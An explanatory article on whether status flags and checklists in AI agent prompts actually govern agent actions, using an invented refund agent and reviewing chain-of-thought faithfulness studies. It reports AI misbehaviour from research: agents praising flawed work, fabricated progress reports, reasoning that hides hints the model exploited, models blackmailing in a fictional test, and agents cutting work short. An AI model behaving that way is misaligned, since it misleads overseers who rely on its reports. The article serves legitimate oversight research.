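# Declared State Variables in Agent Prompts: Do They Govern Actions or Only Describe Them?

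## What are declared state variables in an agent's prompt?

Declared state variables are pieces of text that state where an AI agent's task stands, such as the current step number, a flag marking a check as done, or a count of finished items. The text may be in the agent's prompt or in its output. Many agents keep such a record on long tasks, and their builders often write rules that depend on it, for instance that the agent must not pay anyone until a certain flag is true. The builders are assuming that the record influences what the agent does next, but an agent could record its progress accurately and still choose each action on other grounds.

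### The agent loop

A language model generates text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, computing each token from the text before it. An agent is a language model run in a loop in which it reads a prompt, issues an action such as a web search or a file edit, receives the result, and continues. The software that builds each prompt, runs the actions and stores the records is called a harness (or scaffold). *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical harness for programming tasks. On every turn, this harness assembles the model's input, executes the model's tool calls, and appends the outcome to the history, which is the record of earlier messages, actions and results that the model can read in its prompt.

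The model keeps no working memory between calls. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, documents its main programming interface as stateless, so the calling software sends the whole conversation every time. (A newer beta option lets Anthropic's servers hold the conversation for a few minutes between requests, but this only changes who stores the text.) The same documentation notes that developers can write earlier turns under the model's name. An agent's past is therefore whatever text the calling software supplies, with nothing to distinguish false entries from true ones.

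A model writes text in order, so earlier text can affect later text but not the reverse. If an agent issues a refund and then writes "refund issued" in its status record, the note cannot have caused that refund, though it may affect the next action. *StateAct* (Rozanov and Rei, 2024) has the model write its goal, location and inventory before the action in each turn, so those lines could influence that action.

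Models also write reasoning, which researchers call a chain of thought, before they answer or act. It was first used to write out intermediate calculations that later tokens could build on. According to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a guide for developers, developers can't turn off this "thinking" in some of the company's newest models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2. They can turn it off in Claude Haiku 5.5 if the effort setting, which guides how much the model thinks, is at high or lower. Claude Opus 5.5 still responds directly to easy requests, while Claude Fable 5.2 thinks before almost every reply at high effort settings. So a status record in the prompt can affect an action either directly or through the reasoning. When the model writes no reasoning at that step (a direct action), the record can only affect the action directly.

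### A refund agent

Take an invented case. An online shop runs an agent that handles refunds, and a customer writes in wanting money back for a $12 phone case and a $240 coat. The shop's instructions let the agent refund anything under $20 on request, require an identity check before any larger refund, and cap refunds at two per conversation. The procedure has five steps: find the orders, refund the small items, verify the customer's identity, refund the large items, send a confirmation. Partway through, the prompt contains this status block:

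```
step 3 of 5
identity_verified = false
refunds_issued = 1
```

The harness sends the model the shop's instructions, the conversation so far and the block. The model writes a call to the identity-check tool, using the customer's postcode and the last four digits of their card. The harness runs the check, the details match, and the harness appends that result to the history. The block for the next turn now reads:

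```
step 4 of 5
identity_verified = true
refunds_issued = 1
```

The agent correctly refunds the coat. The refund is consistent with the block, but also with the history, where the tool result a few lines up shows the match. The agent could have ignored the block and done the same thing.

Now suppose the update fails and the flag stays at false. The block is now stale state, meaning that it was correct when written but has since become wrong. An agent that goes by the flag will ask the customer to prove their identity again, while one that goes by the history will refund the coat. The agent's behavior reveals little about which source it used unless the two disagree, as they do here.

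The refund agent's block has three kinds of declared state in it, and builders commonly use two more.

| Kind | In the refund agent | What it ought to change |
|---|---|---|
| Step pointer | `step 3 of 5` | Which part of the procedure comes next |
| Flag | `identity_verified = false` | Whether the agent may refund the coat |
| Counter | `refunds_issued = 1` | How many refunds remain under the cap |
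| Checklist | The five steps, the first two ticked | Which steps the agent still has to do |
| Status ledger | `phone case: refunded; coat: awaiting identity check` | Which item the agent takes up, and how |

The model could do without some of these variables more easily than others. It can often infer the current step from the last action, and it can read the flag's value from a single tool result in the history. A counter is harder to replace, because the model would have to find every refund and add them up. Whether a variable governs actions or only describes them may therefore differ among the five.

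### How this differs from a variable in a program

A programmer would write the shop's rule about the coat as a branch:

```
if amount >= 20 and not identity_verified:
    refuse_refund()
```

Whenever a large refund reaches that line, the program reads the flag, and the flag's value fully determines which branch runs. If no line of code reads a variable, it has no effect, and a programmer can find that out by reading the source.

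In a prompt, `identity_verified = false` is a few tokens among what may be many thousands. The model can use them when computing every later token, so they can influence its action, but nothing guarantees that the action depends on them. How much they matter is determined by the model's training and the rest of the prompt, and reading the prompt alone doesn't reveal it. Setting the flag to false might, for example, make an improper refund less likely without ruling it out.

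Anthropic treats written rules about money this way. Its prompting guide offers a paragraph of instructions for agents that handle payments, including a ban on releasing funds even when a person claims to have approved the transfer. Anthropic warns that this paragraph "guides Claude and doesn't enforce anything", and tells developers to have a person approve each call to any tool that can move money. For an agent that must never pay, it recommends providing a tool that queues a payment for a person to release and no tool that can send one. The paragraph gives instructions and a flag states a fact, but both affect actions only through the model.

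### Who writes the record, what checks it, and what else reads it

Two status blocks with identical wording can work very differently, depending on the machinery behind them.

It matters who writes the block. If the agent writes it, the same model produces both the block and the next action from the same history, so the two will tend to agree even if neither affects the other. If the harness writes it, for example by adding one to `refunds_issued` whenever the payment system reports a success, the value comes from outside the model. Users can also write state. A customer who types "my identity is already verified" has declared state in the prompt, and the shop presumably does not want the agent to act on it.

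State records also differ in whether anything checks them against the world. In a 2026 engineering post on harnesses for long-running software projects, Anthropic reports that agents asked to assess their own work tend to praise it confidently, even when a human can see that it is mediocre. The harness in that post used a separate evaluator agent, which clicked through the running application and failed a stage of work if any criterion fell below a fixed threshold. The evaluator itself needed several rounds of tuning, because in early runs it would find real faults, then dismiss them and approve the work. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* offers a simpler remedy, which is to instruct the model to check each progress claim against a tool result from the same session. In the company's tests, this nearly eliminated fabricated status reports, even on tasks designed to provoke them. Such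 checks make a record more useful to whoever reads it, but they leave open whether the agent acts on it.

Finally, something other than the model may read the recorded state. A progress bar on a customer's screen displays it without changing what the agent can do. An enforcement gate is code between the agent and its tools that refuses actions the recorded state forbids. With a gate, the flag works like a variable in an ordinary program, because its value affects which actions can run.

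Fan and colleagues have both sorts of record in one harness. The model writes a task plan through a tool called `update_plan`, and the harness adds the current plan to the model's input on each later turn, without storing old versions in the history. The plan can affect the next action only through the model's reading of it. The harness also records which files the agent has read during the session. If the agent tries to edit a file it has not read, code rejects the edit and returns an error, whatever the model has concluded about the file. Only an experiment can show whether the plan constrains the agent's actions, whereas the code already ensures that the file record constrains its edits.

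### Why builders use it

Developers usually declare state variables in a prompt because the task is long. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and a long task can exceed it. Performance may suffer well before the window is full. Rozanov and Rei start from the observation that agents stop following the original instruction in longer interactions, and Anthropic reports that models tend to lose coherence as the window fills. With a short status record near the end of the prompt, the model reads the important facts just before it acts.

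Builders also need a way to continue a task past the limit. The harness can replace older parts of the conversation with a summary, which is called compaction, or it can do a reset, clearing the window and starting a fresh agent with a written handoff. Anthropic found resets essential with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which began wrapping up its work early as it approached its perceived limit. Anthropic dropped resets with Claude Opus 4.5, which largely did not wrap up early.

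While the full history is in the prompt, the status block repeats what the model could work out for itself. After a reset, the handoff may be the new agent's only account of the task, in which case it probably affects what the agent does. But an agent with access to the files can often reconstruct its position without it. In its guide, Anthropic calls its latest models "extremely effective at discovering state from the local filesystem" and sometimes prefers a fresh start to compaction for that reason.

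### What current products do

Practice shifted during 2026, and it shifted differently for these two situations.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can keep a written list of tasks, each marked pending, in progress or completed. *Todo Lists*, an earlier version of Anthropic's documentation for this feature, presented the list as standard for jobs of three or more distinct actions on any model. According to the current version, the list is on by default only for Claude Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 and earlier models, because newer models track multi-step work without one. It advises developers using the newer models to turn the list on only if their application reads it, for a log or a progress display.

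OpenAI seems to have made a similar move. Vaughan (2026), in *The `update_plan` Tool Goes Opt-In*, reports that a change merged on 31 August 2026 turned off the step-list tool by default in Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent. Vaughan says part of the problem was that developers had connected the agent to outside task boards, and the model sometimes updated the board, sometimes its own list and sometimes both, until the two disagreed.

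Written state remains standard advice for work that runs over several context windows. Anthropic's guide, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, recommends structured files for state and free text for progress notes. Its sample file marks each test as passing, failing or not started and keeps running totals (200 tests, with 150 passing, 25 failing and 25 not started). In the terms used above, this is a status ledger with counters. A harness that Anthropic published in November 2025 worked similarly. According to AI Engineer (2026), a conference series, its initial step turned a request such as "build a Slack clone" into a feature list, a progress file, and flags that recorded whether each feature passed its tests.

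### Two rival answers

Such a record may govern the agent's actions. If so, the refund agent holds back the coat refund because the block reads `identity_verified = false`, and changing only that value to `true` would make the refund go out. Alternatively, the record may only describe the situation. The agent would then hold back the refund because the conversation shows that no identity check has happened, and it would do so whatever the block contained. The block and the action would agree because they share a cause.

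Product experience gives mixed hints about whether declared state variables govern an agent's actions. Anthropic warns that in very long sessions Claude Fable 5 occasionally offers to hand off its work or trims it, most often when the harness displays a countdown of remaining tokens. The countdown seems to change the agent's behavior in a way its builders did not want, but the effect could come from the number itself or from having a countdown at all. Claude Code's move away from task lists suggests that newer models can keep track of their progress without a written list. This is limited evidence that lists don't govern actions, because an agent that does not need a list may still obey one in its prompt, even if the list is wrong.

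The flag could also do some of each. It might govern the action when the history contains no relevant evidence, but be overridden when a tool result contradicts it. It might change the agent's written reasoning but not its action, or affect models of one size and not another. If the flag governs the action, a stale `false` delays a refund the customer is owed, and a forged `true` sends $240 to a stranger. If it only describes the state, an employee who spots a problem can't stop the refund by setting the flag back to `false`.

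## How can we tell whether declared state governs an action?

The refund agent's flag and history almost always agree, so logs of its work can't show which one the agent follows. To find out, an experimenter has to change one of the two and run the agent again.

### The causal picture

We can set up the problem with three variables. H is the history, including the result of any identity check. S is the declared state, here the value of `identity_verified`. A is the agent's next action, here whether it refunds the coat.

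```
H ───> S ───> A
│             ^
└─────────────┘
```

An arrow means that changing the first variable can change the second. The history affects the flag because the harness sets the flag from the result of the identity check. The history can affect the action both through the flag and directly, because the model reads both the block and the tool result. If the agent writes reasoning before it acts, both routes may run through that reasoning.

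Now remove the arrow from S to A. The harness still sets the flag to `true` exactly when the check succeeds, and the agent refunds the coat exactly when it finds a successful check in the history. The logs will contain only two kinds of case:

| Identity check in the history | Flag | Coat refunded? |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | `true` | Yes |
| None | `false` | No |

The history causes both the flag and the refund, so the flag predicts the refund perfectly without affecting it. An agent that read only the flag would produce the same two rows, so more logs of this kind would not distinguish the two agents. They differ only when the check passed but the flag is `false`, or when there was no check but the flag is `true`, and normal operation produces neither case.

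Language models do sometimes work like this. *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) draws the same triangle between a problem's instructions, the model's written reasoning and its answer. On a given task, only some of the arrows may apply. When GPT-3.5-turbo added six- and nine-digit numbers, putting random digits into its written reasoning barely changed its accuracy (78.2% to 76.4%). Adding a wrong suggested answer to the instructions, with the reasoning left unchanged, cut accuracy to 22.8%. On multiplication, however, random digits in the reasoning reduced the same model's accuracy from 45.4% to zero.

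Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation or Causation*, extended this analysis to newer models such as DeepSeek-R1. When a model's reasoning shares a cause with its answer but doesn't affect the answer, they describe the reasoning as an explanation of a belief the model already holds. They expect most models to do a mixture of reasoning and explaining.

### Setting a variable from outside

P(refund | S=true) is the probability of a refund among cases where the flag happens to be `true`. It equals 1 in the table above, but only because every such case also has a successful check in its history.

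P(refund | do(S=true)) is the chance of a refund when someone sets the flag to `true` from outside, overriding the value the history would have given it. This removes the arrow from H to S in the graph and leaves the others in place. For an agent that ignores the flag, P(refund | do(S=true), H=no check) is 0. Pearl (2013) notes in *Direct and Indirect Effects* that a randomized experiment measures effects of this kind, because the experimenter decides who gets which value.

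Agents are easier to experiment on than people. Pearl points out that measuring some effects would require testing the same patients both with and without a treatment, which is rarely feasible. With an agent, an experimenter can save the prompt, change one line and run the model on both versions. *Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) did this with an agent that moves files, supplying different reasoning to the same saved prompts. The study used greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next token, so that random sampling would not add differences.

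### Influence, governing and constraint

"The flag matters" could mean at least three things, and the evidence for one may not support the others.

```
Influence:    P(A | do(S=s'), H=h)  ≠  P(A | do(S=s), H=h)
              for at least one history h

Governing:    P(A | do(S=s), H=h')  ≈  P(A | do(S=s), H=h)
              for all histories h and h', and S influences A

Constraint:   P(A=a | do(S=s), H=h)  ≈  0
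              for every history h, whenever s forbids action a
```

The declared state S influences the action A if changing S, with the history held fixed, changes the probability of some action. This is a weak claim, because even a flag that lowers the chance of a refund from 96% to 93% has influence.

A declared state governs an action if the history has little effect on the action once the state is fixed. The state must also influence the action, because otherwise any flag would count as governing an agent that refuses every refund. The histories being compared should differ only in the fact that the flag records, such as whether the check passed, since the agent still needs the rest of the history to find out which coat to refund.

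The state S constrains the action A if the agent almost never takes A when S forbids it, whatever the history contains. This is the strongest claim about the forbidden action, because it must hold even when a customer pleads for a refund or the history shows a passed check. It does not cover what the agent does when the flag permits the refund, so a flag can constrain refunds without governing them.

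The answer also depends on whether an experimenter records the action the model attempts or the one that is carried out. Suppose the model tries to refund the coat and code blocks the attempt. The flag then constrains which refunds go out but may not affect what the model tries to do. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) tested an enforcement gate like this.

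### Six tests

Several of the tests below come from research on written reasoning. According to Mouseli and Moayedi, Lanham and colleagues truncated a model's reasoning, inserted mistakes into it, or replaced it with filler. All of these tests also work on a status block.

| Test | In the refund agent | What a change in the action would show |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the state | Remove the whole block | Something about the block mattered: its content, length or format |
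| Replace it with filler | Put neutral text of equal length in its place | The original content mattered, if the filler fits the format |
| Edit one value | Change `true` to `false` and nothing else | That value influences the action |
| Swap in another history's state | Give a conversation with no check the block from one where the check passed | The block as a whole can carry the effect of the other history |
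| Supply an accurate state | Add a correct, current block where there was none or a stale one | The agent can make use of the record |
| Fix the state and change the history | Keep the flag at `false` and add a passed check | The history affects the action by a route that bypasses the flag |

Deleting the state block is the easiest test to run, but its result is probably also the easiest to misread. If the agent still refunds the coat without the block, it may have taken the fact from the tool result instead. That shows the block was unnecessary, but the agent might still have followed a block that was wrong.

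Deletion is more informative when the fact appears nowhere else in the prompt. In *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents*, Jia (2026) gave models a choice of six actions, with the correct one fixed in advance and not shown to them. Qwen2.5-32B chose correctly 99.8% of the time with the full state, and 3.7% of the time after Jia removed the one field that determined the answer. The model clearly used the field, but nothing else in the prompt supplied the same fact, so the result doesn't show which the model would follow if a field and a history disagreed.

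Editing one value is more direct, but other lines in the block can contradict the edit. If an experimenter sets `identity_verified` to `false` but leaves `step 4 of 5` in place, the step number still implies a completed check. An agent that then refunds the coat may be following the step number instead of the edited value. Swapping the whole block avoids this problem, but the experimenter can no longer tell which line made the difference. Jia also ran a version of the swap, giving each model the decisive field from an unrelated case. gpt-5.4-mini followed the wrong field in 96% of trials and qwen3-max in 53%, so the field influenced both models, but gpt-5.4-mini much more reliably.

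Giving the agent an accurate state block tests whether it lacked information. This usually can't show whether the agent follows the block or the history, because the two normally agree. If the agent starts behaving well, it was probably failing to work out the state for itself. If it still takes forbidden actions, lack of information can't be the whole explanation. For this test, Zhang and colleagues used a checklist that was always correct, and Mouseli and Moayedi used a correct table of locked files.

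Only the last test in the table directly checks whether the flag governs the action. If editing the flag has a large effect on the action, then the flag influences it, but the history may have an equally large effect.

### A worked example

Suppose an experimenter has 100 pairs of saved conversations. The conversations in each pair are identical except that the customer passes an identity check in one and no check takes place in the other. The experimenter runs each conversation twice, once with the flag set to `true` and once with it set to `false`, and counts how often the agent refunds the coat. The counts below are invented, and each is out of 100.

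| Invented agent | Check passed, flag `true` | Check passed, flag `false` | No check, flag `true` | No check, flag `false` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History-led | 96 | 95 | 4 | 3 |
| Mixed | 96 | 58 | 34 | 3 |
| Flag-led | 95 | 9 | 91 | 6 |
| Blocked by `false` | 97 | 0 | 12 | 0 |

Ordinary logs contain only the kinds of cases counted in the first and last columns, where the flag agrees with the history. In those cases the four agents look alike, with gaps of 93, 93, 89 and 97 refunds per 100. The differences between them show up in the middle columns, where the flag and the history disagree, and someone has to create those cases on purpose.

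For the mixed agent, the calculation goes as follows:

```
Effect of the flag, check passed:       96 - 58 = 38 points
Effect of the flag, no check:           34 -  3 = 31 points
Effect of the history, flag true:       96 - 34 = 62 points
Effect of the history, flag false:      58 -  3 = 55 points
```

The flag influences the mixed agent a good deal, but it doesn't govern the agent's actions, because changing the history while the flag stays fixed has a larger effect. The flag also doesn't constrain the agent, which still sends 58 refunds when the flag is `false` and the history contains a passed check.

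We can use Pearl's definitions to divide up the 93-point gap in this agent's logs. In a conversation with no check and a `false` flag, the agent sends 3 refunds. From this baseline, changing only the history adds 55 points, the natural direct effect. Changing only the flag, to the value it would have had if the check had passed, adds 31 points, the natural indirect effect. The remaining 7 points appear only when both change at once. *Making Reasoning Matter* (2024) applies the same division to written reasoning. It treats a high direct effect as a sign that the model relies more on the problem than on its reasoning steps, and a high indirect effect as a sign of the reverse.

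The history-led agent is the one whose flag only describes. Changing its flag moves one refund in 100, while changing the history moves 92.

The flag governs the flag-led agent. Changing the flag shifts the refund rate by 86 percentage points after a passed identity check and by 85 without one, while changing the history with the flag fixed shifts only 3 or 4 refunds per 100 customers. However, the flag doesn't fully constrain the agent, since 6 of the 100 customers with no identity check and a `false` flag still get their $240.

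In the last row, `false` stops every refund, but `true` doesn't guarantee one. With the flag at `true`, changing the history still changes the count by 85 points, so the flag appears to constrain the refund without governing it. A shop might well prefer this, because the agent refunds 12 of every 100 unverified customers when `true` is forged, while the flag-led agent refunds 91. However, with zero refunds in 100 trials, the 95% confidence interval still includes rates up to about 3%, and customers who want to cheat will look for the conversations in which the agent fails.

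Because each conversation appears in both versions, the experimenter can also count how many decisions changed in each direction. The mixed agent's drop from 96 to 58 might consist of 40 refunds that stopped and 2 that started. McNemar's test, which Bao and colleagues used, compares the two counts to assess whether chance could plausibly explain the imbalance, and for this agent it could not.

Finally, suppose the experimenter deletes the mixed agent's block in the conversations with a passed check, and refunds fall only from 96 to 90. Replacing the block with neutral filler instead gives 92 refunds, so the content effect (the change caused by what the block states, rather than by its presence) is 4 points. Someone who ran only these two tests might conclude that the block hardly matters, although changing its flag to `false` would reduce refunds by a net 38.

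### What can go wrong

A status block adds tokens as well as facts. Extra tokens give the model room for more computation, so even text that carries no information may improve its answers. Mouseli and Moayedi cite earlier work in which filler sometimes did as well as real reasoning. Comparing prompts with and without a status block therefore mixes the effect of the facts with the effect of the added tokens. Replacing the block with filler of equal length helps to separate the two, and so does changing `true` to `false`, which leaves the length almost unchanged.

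Deletion also changes the format the model is used to. If the harness has supplied a status block on every turn, a prompt without one is unusual, and the agent might become cautious or erratic for that reason. Filler can be just as unusual. *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) found that replacing part of Qwen3-8B's reasoning with neutral filler changed more decisions than cutting it, so cutting alone had overstated how much the content mattered.

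The model may also notice that text has been edited. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, inserted text into models' earlier output and then asked the models whether they had written it. Claude Opus 4.5 identified 9–35% of insertions that went against its usual preferences, and never denied writing text that was its own. After a fabricated earlier reply, it returned to its usual preference in 28% of trials while still accepting the reply as its own. In a separate test, the model cited hidden formatting tags left behind by the evaluation software as evidence that text was not genuine.

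Open models seem to notice changes to their reasoning less often. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-235B-Thinking. Without a warning, the models detected changes no better than chance, and when warned that someone might have altered their reasoning, they usually did only slightly better. When told that their reasoning contained an inserted step, they found it 42.5% to 89.5% of the time, depending on the model, if the step was irrelevant to the problem.

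An edit can fail even if the model never identifies it as foreign. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tried to discourage reasoning models from blackmail in a fictional scenario by adding sentences to their reasoning. Sentences that were handwritten or taken from other contexts had almost no effect. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model had generated at that point had much larger effects, sometimes eliminating blackmail. An experimenter who writes an awkward note into an agent's record could therefore wrongly conclude that notes don't matter.

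A harness-written flag is probably less prone to this problem, because `true` and `false` are both normal values in the same slot. For notes the agent writes itself, it would be safer to have the model produce several versions and select one with the required content.

The model can also undo the effect of an edit. Macar and colleagues found that when someone removes an idea from a model's reasoning, the model often regenerates it later. In *Project Ariadne*, Khanzadeh (2026) reversed a step in a GPT-4o agent's reasoning and reports that the agent often noticed the contradiction and returned to its original answer. If the refund agent reads a false flag, checks the history and decides the flag is stale, its final action won't change, even though the flag has affected its reasoning and may have led it to check the history more closely.

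A score that counts only violations can also mislead. Suppose, in another invented case, that adding a status block cuts improper refunds from 20 to 5 among 100 unverified customers, but also cuts refunds from 96 to 24 among 100 verified customers. Both fall by three quarters, so improper refunds make up 17% of all refunds before the change (20 of 116) and after it (5 of 29). The block has made the agent more reluctant to refund anyone, without making it better at telling the two groups apart.

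For this reason, Mouseli and Moayedi count attempts separately and divide violations by attempts. That ratio alone would not show that the agent had stopped serving most verified customers, so the number of correct actions is also needed. Zhang and colleagues count it as an error when an agent fails to carry out a permitted step, as well as when it takes a forbidden action.

### Why an influential record can still mislead

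Even a flawless experiment can show only that the flag governs the refund, not that the flag is true. A forged `true` can cause the agent to refund an unverified customer, and a false value can do more damage when the flag governs the action more strongly.

A record can influence a decision without fully explaining it. Suppose a customer's threat to leave a bad review leads the agent to write "coat: eligible for refund" in its status ledger. If deleting that line would stop the refund, the line is a cause of the refund, but the ledger still doesn't mention the threat.

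Macar and colleagues showed something similar with a version of DeepSeek-R1 based on Qwen-14B. They gave it multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a statement that a professor favored answer B, and collected reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then added that reasoning, one sentence at a time, to prompts without the hint. As they added more sentences, the model became more likely to give the hinted answer, usually gradually. The reasoning therefore influenced the answer even though it omitted one of the main reasons for it.

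Written reasoning is faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer or action. A text can affect an action without being faithful, so researchers treat faithfulness separately from influence on actions. Jia likewise limits "causal" to what happens when an experimenter changes the prompt, without claiming that the text identifies a mechanism inside the model.

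## What do tests of chain-of-thought faithfulness lead us to expect?

Most direct evidence on status blocks dates from 2026, but researchers have been testing written reasoning since 2023. A model can read both kinds of text before it acts, so the older results are a reasonable basis for predicting how a status block will affect its actions, although nearly all of those results come from question answering.

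### The founding experiments

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues took questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, and slanted the prompts toward a particular answer. For example, they arranged the worked examples so that the positions of the correct options followed a pattern, or attributed an answer to an authority. The models' answers followed the bias, but their explanations gave other reasons and never mentioned it.

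This showed that the explanations were incomplete, but not whether they had any effect on the answers. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested for an effect in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* by altering the reasoning. They used a 175-billion-parameter model trained as a helpful assistant, and collected 100 samples of reasoning for each question in eight multiple-choice tasks. The samples averaged four sentences. In one test, they cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for an answer. In another, they had a second model put a mistake into one sentence, then let the original model continue.

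| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Effect of cutting | Effect of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The last two columns give roughly the share of answers that changed, averaged over all the places where the researchers cut or altered the reasoning. The model relied heavily on its reasoning for algebra and hardly at all for school science. LogiQA is unusual because reasoning barely improved accuracy there but still changed many answers. A checklist could likewise change an agent's actions without raising its success rate, and a comparison of success rates would not show this effect.

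Lanham and colleagues also replaced the reasoning with strings of dots. Accuracy did not rise on any task, so the extra tokens alone could not explain why reasoning helped. That result no longer holds for every model. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, gave 13 models the numbers from 1 to 100 as filler before they answered. Claude Opus 4.5 improved from 71.8% to 81.8% on four-digit multiplication, while Qwen3-235B gained nothing. The gains were small compared with those from real reasoning, but they suggest that a status block could help some newer models just by adding tokens, whatever its content.

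Filler can also make a model perform worse. Lists of animals or fruit cut Qwen3.5-397B's multiplication accuracy from about 90% to near zero, as the model stopped using its short answer format and produced long outputs. An experimenter who replaces a status block with filler should therefore try several kinds of filler before attributing a change to the missing facts.

### Do models mention the hints they use?

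Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, asked Turpin's question about reasoning models, which developers train to reason at length before answering. They added six kinds of hints to multiple-choice questions and examined the cases where a hint had influenced the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%, according to Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*. When training with rewards led models to exploit hints more often, they mentioned this in their reasoning less than 2% of the time.

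Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. The hints changed the model's answer in 10,276 runs, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice Chen's figure, but Young used more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgment, and the model may have changed between the tests. A second method of classifying the same runs gave an overall rate of 82.6%. These percentages depend too much on the method to be treated as fixed properties of the models, but every version of the test found many cases where the reasoning left out a hint that had changed the answer.

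Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, tested conditions closer to those agents face. They gave 15 open-weight models, including Kimi K2.6 and the 1.6-trillion-parameter DeepSeek V4 Pro, prompts containing evidence of the user's preferences, such as their politics. The same text appeared either in the user's message or in a tool result. When an answer followed the preference, the model's reasoning was less likely to record a decision to tailor it if the evidence had come from a tool. This was true of all 15 models, with differences ranging from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Agents get much of their information from tools, so their reasoning may be an especially poor guide to what influenced them.

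For many of the newest closed models, outsiders see only a summary of the reasoning, so they can't run these tests in quite the same way.

### Text with no effect and text with omissions

Lanham's experiments test whether the reasoning affects the answer, and the hint experiments test whether it mentions a hint that affected the answer. Reasoning can easily pass one test and fail the other. In Macar and colleagues' hint experiment, for example, the reasoning omitted the hint but still affected the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) makes a similar distinction. It replaces reasoning that fails the hint test with three dots and counts the original reasoning as faithful if the answer changes.

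For a status block, having no effect is a more serious fault than leaving out other influences on the agent. The shop sets `identity_verified = false` to stop a refund, so the flag works if it reliably does that, even if it omits everything else that influenced the agent. If the flag has no effect, the shop has less control than it thinks, however accurate the flag is. Omissions matter more when somebody later reads an agent's status ledger to find out why it sent the money.

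A status block resembles the hints in these experiments more than it resembles the model's reasoning, because someone other than the model has usually put it in the prompt. One of Young's hints was an answer key inside machine-readable tags, much like a flag written by a harness. Another was a statement that the model had chosen a certain answer in a previous conversation. Averaged over the six kinds, a hint switched the answer to its target in 20.2% of runs for MiniMax-M2.5 and 44.6% for Qwen3.5-27B, with the other ten models in between. A single line can therefore change what a model does, but in most runs these hints didn't.

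When the claim about a previous conversation changed an answer, the reasoning acknowledged it only 35.5% of the time, the lowest rate among the five hints that added text. An agent could therefore follow a status line without mentioning it, so searching its reasoning for the flag's name won't settle whether the flag had an effect.

### What a model has to write down

The difference between algebra and school science is plausibly due to how models compute. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) note that a model may write out its reasoning because it can't do the task otherwise (necessity) or because it tends to do so anyway (propensity).

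The necessity argument starts from the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models. A transformer computes each token by passing information up through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer can use what lower layers computed at the same position and at earlier ones, but nothing flows back down. The model can return a result from the top of the stack to the bottom only by writing it as a token, which becomes input on the next pass. A calculation that needs more successive steps than the stack can perform must therefore go through written text at some point.

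Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) define a measure of this in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They treat the model as a circuit of simple operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, and mark the points a person can read, such as written tokens.

```
Depth(f)             = the longest path from input to output,
                       in the shallowest circuit that computes f

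Opaque serial depth  = the largest Depth(f_u)
                       over all readable points u
```

Here f_u is the function that computes the readable point u from the readable points before it. The definition also limits the circuit's size, because otherwise a very large lookup table could make almost any function count as shallow.

Depth is the number of steps that must be done in sequence. Adding eight numbers one at a time takes seven successive additions, but adding them in pairs takes three rounds (eight numbers become four, then two, then one). Adding n numbers in pairs takes about log₂ n rounds. For Google's Gemma 3 27B with T tokens of text, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate an upper bound on depth of 11,322 + 20 × log₂ T, or 11,662 at the model's maximum length. The steps in this bound are elementary arithmetic operations, not steps of reasoning. Doubling the length of an agent's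 history adds only 20 to the bound, so a longer history gives the model much more to read but almost no extra depth for processing it.

The experiments mostly fit the argument. Lanham and colleagues gave models sums of 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers, and reasoning changed the answer less often for easier sums and in larger models. Sums require little circuit depth, so the practical limit must depend on what a model has learned to do without writing out its reasoning as well as on its depth. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) compared hints that stated an answer with hints that required a calculation to decode. Its replication in eleven models supports an earlier finding that models struggle to hide reasoning they need.

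Models are doing more unwritten reasoning, though apparently not because they are getting much deeper. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) find that depth has risen slowly in open-weight models, and they quote OpenAI's chief scientist, who put the depth of the company's frontier models, including Astra, within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Designs that feed a model's internal state back into it without turning it into text could raise depth sharply. Models also do more with similar depth. With no written reasoning, GPT-5.5 solved 99.8% of Baherwani's problems with five to seven nested arithmetic operations, while Qwen3-235B solved 11.0%.

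### Predictions for a flag, a counter and a rebuilt state

The necessity argument shows only that a model has to rely on some text when a computation is too long for one pass. When the computation is short enough, the model may use the text or ignore it, and the argument doesn't establish which.

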